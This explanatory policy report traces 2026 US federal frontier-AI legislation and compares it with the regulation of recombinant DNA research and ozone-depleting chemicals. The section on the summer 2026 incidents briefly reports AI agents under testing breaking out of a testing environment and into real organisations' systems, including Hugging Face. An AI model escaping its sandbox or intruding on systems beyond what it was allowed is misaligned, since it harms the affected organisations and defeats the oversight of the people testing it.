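The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn minimum standards set by the states into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to get state measures struck down in court.

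The sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its duties increase with the developer's size. The table summarises the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
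| Large frontier | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

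These duties go further than SB 53 in several ways. California lets a developer decide how ambitious its safety framework will be, whereas the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, so they would probably have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

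The licensed organisations would judge whether a company's precautions were enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder than the job of the auditors in Illinois, who mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the annual probability of the disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. The bill would leave this calculation, which legislators have been unable to agree on, to private assessors. It sets no fine for failing the assessment, but the developer would have to explain how it was responding, and the public could read a redacted report.

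The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

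The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before any harm had occurred. The figures match those in Anthropic's draft bill, but Anthropic would make the government persuade a judge before it halted a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would act first, and a court could later overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. In exchange, developers would get some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on the same grounds.

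One weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### What the July bill would do to state laws

The July bill's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, although most such obligations are procedural. States could still protect children, apply general laws, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

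The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the clause targets. But the clause is unclear, and a court would have to decide whether an obligation in a law passed in 2025 counts as "new". The clause also doesn't directly address bans on releasing dangerous models. Read literally, it might stop New York from requiring an incident report but allow the release ban that Governor Hochul removed. However, another passage protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no obligations on developers, which suggests that the release ban would be forbidden too.

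CCIA's $600 billion estimate can't be used to support the FRONTIER Act. CCIA estimated the effect of overriding state AI laws in general, and most of that effect came from ordinary businesses adopting AI faster. The bill would override only state rules for developers about catastrophic risk, and would leave states free to regulate the employers, hospitals and banks that adopt AI.

### Committees and the November rewrite

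The June draft covered so many subjects that it might have gone to as many as eight House committees, each of which could have delayed it, so the sponsors divided it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

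The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), last updated in September, showed no action after the day the bill was introduced. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could combine the parts of the package into one bill and vote on it in December. Dividing the package helped the less controversial parts, such as research and education, but left one committee to settle the dispute over preemption.

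The midterm elections on 3 November then changed the terms of the bargain by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

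At the start of December 2026, Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

Floor preemption should make the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to turn into law. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives to override him. Companies also gain little from a federal floor, because they would still have to follow any stricter state law. Blackburn's March 2026 draft may offer a way to compromise, since Mondaq reports that it would override state laws only where they conflict with the federal one.

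Committees will remain an obstacle under the Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Did the break-ins move Congress?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into the computer systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. Part of a predicted harm had now happened, and the incidents offer a test of whether that prompts legislators to act.

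Some reactions clearly refer to specific AI incidents. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Republican Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", and that such incidents should not stay hidden (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Axios reported in September that Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk in October. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

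The table compares what Trahan and Obernolte proposed before the incidents with what followed. The June and July incident deadlines come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) and the bill text.

| | June draft, before the incidents | July bill, introduced the week they became public | Trahan's November rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Wider reporting |
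| Outside review | Every six months | Yearly audit, plus a review at least every six months for the largest developers | Adds audits of AI systems that build other models |
| State laws | No rules on AI development for three years | No developer rules on three subjects, with no expiry date | Stricter state laws survive |

Most of the July bill can't have been a response to the incidents. Its text is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, and the June draft already contained safety frameworks, incident reports and outside reviews. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes that draft's reviewers as checking both compliance and whether developers' precautions were adequate. The shorter reporting deadline might have been a response to the break-ins, but New York had already adopted a 72-hour deadline. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited the changes to researchers,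 experts and civil society groups who had commented on the draft.

Floor preemption looks more like a result of the election than of the break-ins. Trahan introduced a bill without it in July, soon after the break-ins, and proposed floor preemption 16 days after Democrats won the House. She no longer needed to offer Republicans as much, and many in her own party had disliked the earlier terms. The wider incident reporting is easier to connect to the break-ins, but the duties for AI that builds AI address a concern researchers had long before July.

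It is also hard to say how much the incidents contributed to the Democrats' victory. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the result combined two issues, so someone angry about a data centre raising local electricity bills might have given the same answer as someone worried about rogue agents or losing a job. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. And most Americans already wanted more regulation before the break-ins. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier that year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

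Evidence of what AI models could do had already shifted the administration's position slightly. In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Trump's June order instead set up only a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government early access. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the Obernolte–Trahan draft directly after that order and the passage of Illinois's bill. The sponsors therefore had other reasons to act before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

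The incidents probably made AI safety more urgent in Congress. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo, complained that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. In November, more than two dozen representatives from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus is better evidence of the incidents' influence than Trahan's rewrite, because the election gave its Republican members no obvious reason to join.

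But by December the break-ins had not produced a federal statute. Four months is a short time for Congress, which took most of the 1980s to amend the Clean Air Act. Congress has acted on AI when the victims were easier to picture. In 2025, it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual images shared without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and in May 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to protect children from chatbots. The victims of the summer's break-ins were mostly organisations that had to repair their computer systems, and few voters would have identified with them.

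## Recombinant DNA: research rules without a statute, 1974–1980

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA at specific points with enzymes and join pieces that came from different species. They could then put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium that copied it as it multiplied. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Some biologists feared that an altered strain would escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or genes from a cancer-causing virus. The technique had not harmed anyone. Unusually, the people who warned about it were those whose work a rule would restrict.

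### From a pause to guidelines

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him and objected to putting the combined genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work. There was already some reassuring evidence about the virus. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, notes that SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and that the available information on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, during most of the controversy.

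By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to *Science*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would hold up worthwhile research. They also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international conference.

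Like the 2026 White House accord on AI, the pause had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. On the third evening, lawyers told them about their liability for injuries, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their research. Fredrickson thinks these warnings made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The next day they voted to replace the pause with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter.

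The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) explained the principle behind these rules, which was that containment should be stricter when the estimated risk is higher. It described four levels of containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria that are unlikely to survive outside it, and similarly weakened vectors, the viruses or loops of DNA that carry the new genes.

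| Estimated risk | Main physical precautions | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Also restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces a mist | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Also gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
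| High | Also airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria needed moderate-risk containment and a weakened strain of bacteria, because warm-blooded animals, and primates in particular, seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. She could copy frog DNA in a low-risk laboratory with the safest available strain, unless the frog made something known to be dangerous. She could later move a piece of the monkey DNA to a less strict laboratory if she had fully identified it and safer bacteria were available.

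The two forms of containment reinforce each other. To use invented numbers, if one bacterium in a million escapes from the laboratory and one escaped bacterium in a million survives, only one in a trillion does both. Multiplying the odds is reasonable because a leaking safety cabinet does not make a weakened bacterium any hardier.

To use this scheme, scientists mainly had to rank experiments by risk. People who disagreed about the probability of an epidemic could still agree that monkey DNA was riskier than frog DNA. They also had to decide how strict each level should be, and they argued about that until the last hour of the conference. Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them in either direction. They also wanted to defer some experiments, including any that used genes for toxins.

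The NIH guidelines kept the four laboratory levels and the combination of physical and biological barriers. The Congressional Research Service (1982) wrote that the scheme assigned containment according to "perceived hypothetical risk".

### Rules without a vote

NIH issued its guidelines less than two years after the 1974 letter. It could move quickly partly because the scientists, the organised group that would normally fight such rules, had asked for them and helped to write them. The scientists wanted to resume their experiments and feared that someone else would impose worse restrictions.

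NIH also did not need new authority from Congress. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that its director could already set guidelines for the research it funded, without a hearing or public comment. The director held a public hearing anyway, in February 1976, to reduce tension and prepare for criticism. But he issued the guidelines without waiting for an environmental impact statement, although officials had warned that this might violate federal law. Scientists were starting to feel less bound by the Asilomar agreements, and some communities were threatening to ban the research. In 1977, the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff sued that year to block a study designed to measure the risk, and in March 1978 a court refused to stop the study.

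The guidelines were more than advice because the federal government paid for most of the research, and a scientist who ignored them could lose federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised recombinant DNA treatment on two patients. NIH then imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years.

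NIH's only penalty was to withhold funds, and it never had authority over most commercial biotechnology firms, according to *Regulation of Biotechnology Products*, an article in the *Ohio Journal of Science*. This mattered little at first because few firms used the technique. Drug companies were only starting to adopt it in 1977 and said they followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to a magazine article that Fornell (1977), a patent administrator, enclosed with a letter about lobbying. With so few companies involved, hardly anyone had a commercial reason to oppose the rules.

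### Cambridge acts and Congress does not

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone outside the laboratories. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop the research at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* reported his warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to pause experiments that needed the second-strictest type of laboratory while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and allowed the work to resume under a binding ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

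Senator Edward Kennedy had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. His 1975 bill to create a study commission failed. In July 1976 he and Senator Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law. By the spring of 1977, there was nearly a consensus that Congress would pass one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977).

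Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it. His version would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists. That majority answered Kennedy's complaint about private policymaking, but many biologists saw it as giving control of their experiments to people who did not understand the work.

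Representatives Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers prepared a milder bill after Kennedy's approach stalled. It would have applied the NIH safety rules to everyone for two years, with a civil fine of $5,000, and let the government quickly exempt harmless work. Fredrickson called it the most promising solution so far, but it did not become law either.

### Lobbying and new evidence

At first, many researchers wanted a federal law because uniform rules would protect them from strict local ones. They began lobbying hard against the stronger bills in 1977, after NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposals, including the penalties.

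Universities lobbied for federal preemption of local rules, while environmental groups lobbied against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's original bill when an amendment weakened the preemption clause. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill, but congressional staff said the draft had procedural errors.

The evidence about the danger was changing at the same time. In June 1977 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about the bacteria, and concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Two British scientists had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 rarely passed genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson later regretted that more experts on infection had not been consulted on the guidelines.

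The change of mind was persuasive because it came from scientists who had earlier called for caution. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had argued in 1974 for tighter restrictions than Berg's, but in April 1977 he wrote to NIH that the danger was much smaller than he had thought. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that Congress was moving towards a law just as several of the people who had first raised the alarm were deciding that the work could be safe.

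The lobbying and the evidence both grew stronger in 1977, so their effects are hard to separate. Lobbying probably did more to stop Kennedy's version, whose commission and penalties were the scientists' main targets. It explains less well why the two-year bill failed, because that bill dropped the commission and had the NIH director's support. By then the new evidence had made any law seem less urgent, and the guidelines already covered most of the research.

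Congress also slowed its own bills in 1977. In his account, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the two-year bill, blamed a "deluge" of amendments about procedure. He thought many scientists had misunderstood administrative law, and said nobody in Congress had proposed safety standards other than NIH's. If he was right, legislators agreed on the precautions but ran out of time arguing about who would enforce them and whether cities could set stricter rules. Zimmerman wanted a bill to pass, so he had reason to play down the scientists' other objections.

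### Relaxing the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of their publication. The advisory committee began revising them in January 1977, but NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. Critics demanded more consultation, and officials at NIH's parent department examined the new draft closely. After two public hearings and 170 letters on the final proposal, the revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. Relaxing the rules had taken two years, compared with 16 months from Asilomar to the first guidelines.

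The new version exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and included a procedure for further changes. The department also added more members of the public to the advisory committee. In 1980 some of the Asilomar organisers proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. NIH kept the committee but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 it had left most remaining oversight to local institutions. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production to the committee, although NIH could not compel them to.

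The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the precautions set research back by two or three years at most. He blames the delay more on the lack of a revision procedure than on the strictness of the original rules. Walters approved of the system, however, and his estimate is a judgement. Even if it is right on average, the delay could have been much longer for scientists who had no access to a high-containment laboratory.

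A statute might have made the delay longer. Under Kennedy's bill, a commission with its own staff and licensing powers would have had to agree to relax the rules. The two-year bill would have been less likely to prolong the delay because it would have expired.

### Cheap insurance or a false alarm?

In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes had been largely ill-founded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that three decades of recombinant DNA research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen.

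The containment rules are a poor explanation for this in the years after 1979, when scientists did far more experiments under much weaker rules. The danger from ordinary experiments was probably small all along. The record is less informative about the most hazardous experiments, such as those with toxin genes, because scientists deferred them at first.

Walters still considers the caution prudent, because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. Fredrickson argues that to judge Asilomar fairly, we must ignore both the absence of disasters and the enormous benefits of the research, since the participants could not have known about either. This is the right way to judge their decision, but a legislator deciding how seriously to take the next warning should also count past warnings, like this one, where the feared harm did not occur.

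Whether the precautions were worthwhile depends on how much the delay cost. Suppose the research would eventually bring benefits of $10 billion a year. Delaying all of them by two years would cost about $20 billion, so precautions against a $1 trillion disaster would pay for themselves only if they cut its probability by at least two percentage points. With benefits of $1 billion a year, a cut of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. Scientists in 1975 did not know how large the benefits would be or how likely a disaster was.

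They could, however, learn about the probability fairly quickly, which made waiting valuable. But Fredrickson writes that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" by limiting the experiments that could have measured them. Such a precaution has fewer drawbacks if it exempts research into the danger, as the two-year House bill would have done, and if the people who write it decide at the start how to loosen it.

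## Ozone-depleting chemicals: limits agreed before the cause was confirmed

Further research made the predicted harm from recombinant DNA look less likely, but the evidence of harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) weakened for several years and then became much stronger. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because they were cheap and did not poison people or catch fire. In September 1987, industrialised countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, although scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica.

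### The 1974 hypothesis

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, high above the ground, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that CFCs would thin this layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

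Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). A free oxygen atom then reacts with the ClO and releases the chlorine, which can break down another ozone molecule. Because these reactions don't use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland's prediction rested partly on measurements. The British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Chemists had also measured the speed of the main reactions in laboratories. But nobody had detected any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. Molina and Rowland had to estimate how quickly air carries the chemicals upwards, so they could say only that a CFC molecule would last between 40 and 150 years. They also left out reactions on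 the surface of particles, because scientists knew almost nothing about them. Scientists later found that reactions on cloud particles were central to the ozone loss over Antarctica.

CFCs' long lifetimes made waiting risky. In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production. If a molecule lasts 100 years on average and production stays constant, the stock levels off at 100 years' worth, 20 times the 1974 amount. CFCs also take time to reach the ozone layer, so the damage would keep growing for a while after production stopped. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites a 1971 estimate that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

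### Why aerosols came first

American consumers reacted before the government did, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half within a few years. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required warning labels.

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health or welfare. This standard of evidence was unusually clear for a harm that was only predicted, because the agency did not have to show that any ozone had disappeared. However, the EPA banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 under another law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had helped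 to draft.

The ban covered aerosol sprays, the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Manufacturers could use a different propellant, and customers could buy products that did not come in spray cans. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%, at little cost to the public. CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigerators, because the older coolants were flammable or toxic.

DuPont did lose about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of the company's strategy. One of its executives had told a Senate panel that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative", a complaint that opponents of California's SB 1047 later made about AI disasters. DuPont also said in 1975 that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. Those figures describe the size of the industries rather than the cost of replacing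 the propellant in aerosol products such as deodorant.

### The stall of the early 1980s

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan. President Reagan took office the next year, and his administration had little interest in new restrictions.

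The evidence also moved in the industry's favour. In 1982 and 1983 the academy lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%. Nobody had yet observed the predicted damage, a point DuPont had made in a 1979 statement quoted in *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper. Members of the American delegation to international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

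It was therefore reasonable to be less worried in 1983 than in 1980. But even the lower forecast implied 14,000–28,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year, if the 1971 estimate was right. The country made poor use of the delay. DuPont spent $3–4 million a year on substitutes in the 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. Its chairman later explained that the substitutes could not compete with CFCs because they cost more. The use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam kept growing, and by the middle of the decade this growth had more than offset the fall in their use in aerosols.

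European governments had been sceptical all along. Britain exported large amounts of CFCs, and one of its biggest companies, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), made them. In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFC aerosols, began asking other countries to do the same. This would have cost the United States almost nothing. The talks were deadlocked by 1984.

### What negotiators knew in 1987

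In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. No model had predicted such a large or rapid loss. Some scientists blamed chlorine from industrial chemicals, while others thought the cause was natural.

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | Countries sign a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention |
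| 1986 | An international assessment predicts large ozone losses if CFC use keeps growing | DuPont supports an international limit |
| 16 September 1987 | Scientists still disagree about what causes the hole | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| Soon afterwards | Research aircraft find chlorine monoxide in the hole | |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel confirms the link and finds losses over the northern hemisphere | The US Senate approves the protocol; DuPont promises to stop making CFCs |
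| June 1990 | | Countries agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

When they signed, negotiators knew that CFCs were accumulating, that chlorine destroys ozone in a laboratory, that models predicted serious losses if production grew, and that a huge seasonal hole had appeared. They did not know for certain that CFCs had caused the hole, or that ozone was already thinning over the places where most people live. The panel later found a decline of 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and up to 6% in winter. It reported six months after the Montreal negotiations ended, although Sunstein lists it among the assessments that helped lead to them. The Senate's unanimous vote, on 14 March 1988, also came before the panel's report, which is dated a day later.

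Governments did not wait for proof of the cause before agreeing to the protocol, as people who admire it as an act of precaution point out, but they did have 13 years of research and a measured loss of ozone to go on. The chemical companies said afterwards that they had simply followed the science once it was clear, which is true only of what they did in 1988. In the terms used for AI, the ozone loss was observed in 1987, while the illness it might cause was still a forecast harm.

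The protocol was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, and the European Community, which had wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so that a producer could not escape the rules by moving to one.

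### A $21 billion forecast

Reagan's budget office was sceptical of strict limits, while the EPA wanted them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the benefits far exceeded the costs, whether it used the EPA's cost estimate or the industry's. Sunstein gives the EPA's figures for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | All countries follow the protocol | Only the United States follows it |
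|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing about five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The total depends heavily on the value the EPA put on each life and on how little it discounted deaths more than a century away, but it could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Suppose the benefits were as large as the EPA said if CFCs destroyed ozone, and zero if they did not. The protocol would then be worth its cost if there was more than a 0.6% chance that the theory was right, or about 1.5% if the United States acted alone. Few scientists in 1987 would have put the chance anywhere near that low, so legislators did not need to agree on a probability.

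Sunstein reports that the cost was lower than $21 billion because of new technology, though he gives no final figure. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how electronics companies, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, avoided buying the expensive replacement by switching to water-based cleaning or no longer cleaning the boards. Where companies did need a new chemical, it made up a small part of the finished product's price. For example, if a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a coolant that cost ten times as much would raise the refrigerator's price by only 3%.

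Sunstein cites a 1997 Canadian study that estimated the protocol's global costs from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion and its benefits at more than $1.1 trillion. Much of that was still a forecast in 1997. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* rejects the claim that the protocol averted a crisis at minimal cost. A cost of $235 billion is not minimal, but by these estimates the benefits were nearly five times as large.

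### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support an international limit on CFCs. The decision was surprising because the company had led the opposition, and there are several explanations for it.

DuPont said it was following the science. In June 1986, two of its scientists had modelled the effect of growing production and found significant ozone losses in almost every case. The timing of its second shift also supports this account. In early 1988, DuPont told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Within weeks, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, it promised to stop making CFCs.

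But DuPont also expected to make money. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager who later said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of DuPont's sales, and profits were poor because the aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so the company needed governments to create the market.

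DuPont also feared a stricter American law. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while their European competitors carried on as before. An international agreement would at least bind ICI too. Smith's chronology shows that the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, which contradicts some people's suggestion that DuPont acted because its patents were running out.

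The prospect of profit alone can't explain why DuPont accepted limits when it did. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, and its CFC business was already doing badly in the early 1980s, yet the company opposed new limits and stopped paying for research. By 1986 the ozone hole had changed the politics, and DuPont's managers thought Congress or the EPA would act with or without them. Poor profits probably made it easier to accept limits.

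The switch from CFCs to substitutes was also less profitable than producers had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs in 1990 and restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont planned to sell. Electronics companies had found other ways to clean their products.

### Were substitutes ready?

European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes before it called for limits. Others have since claimed that replacements were readily available before the Montreal Protocol, which would make the agreement much less impressive.

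Dugoua (2021) tested this claim in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*. She counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes for CFCs, and compared the counts with those for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Research on the substitutes was flat before 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave increases of about 135% and 180%.

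Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after governments signed, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them. Smith's account also counts against a secret breakthrough, because DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average until 1988.

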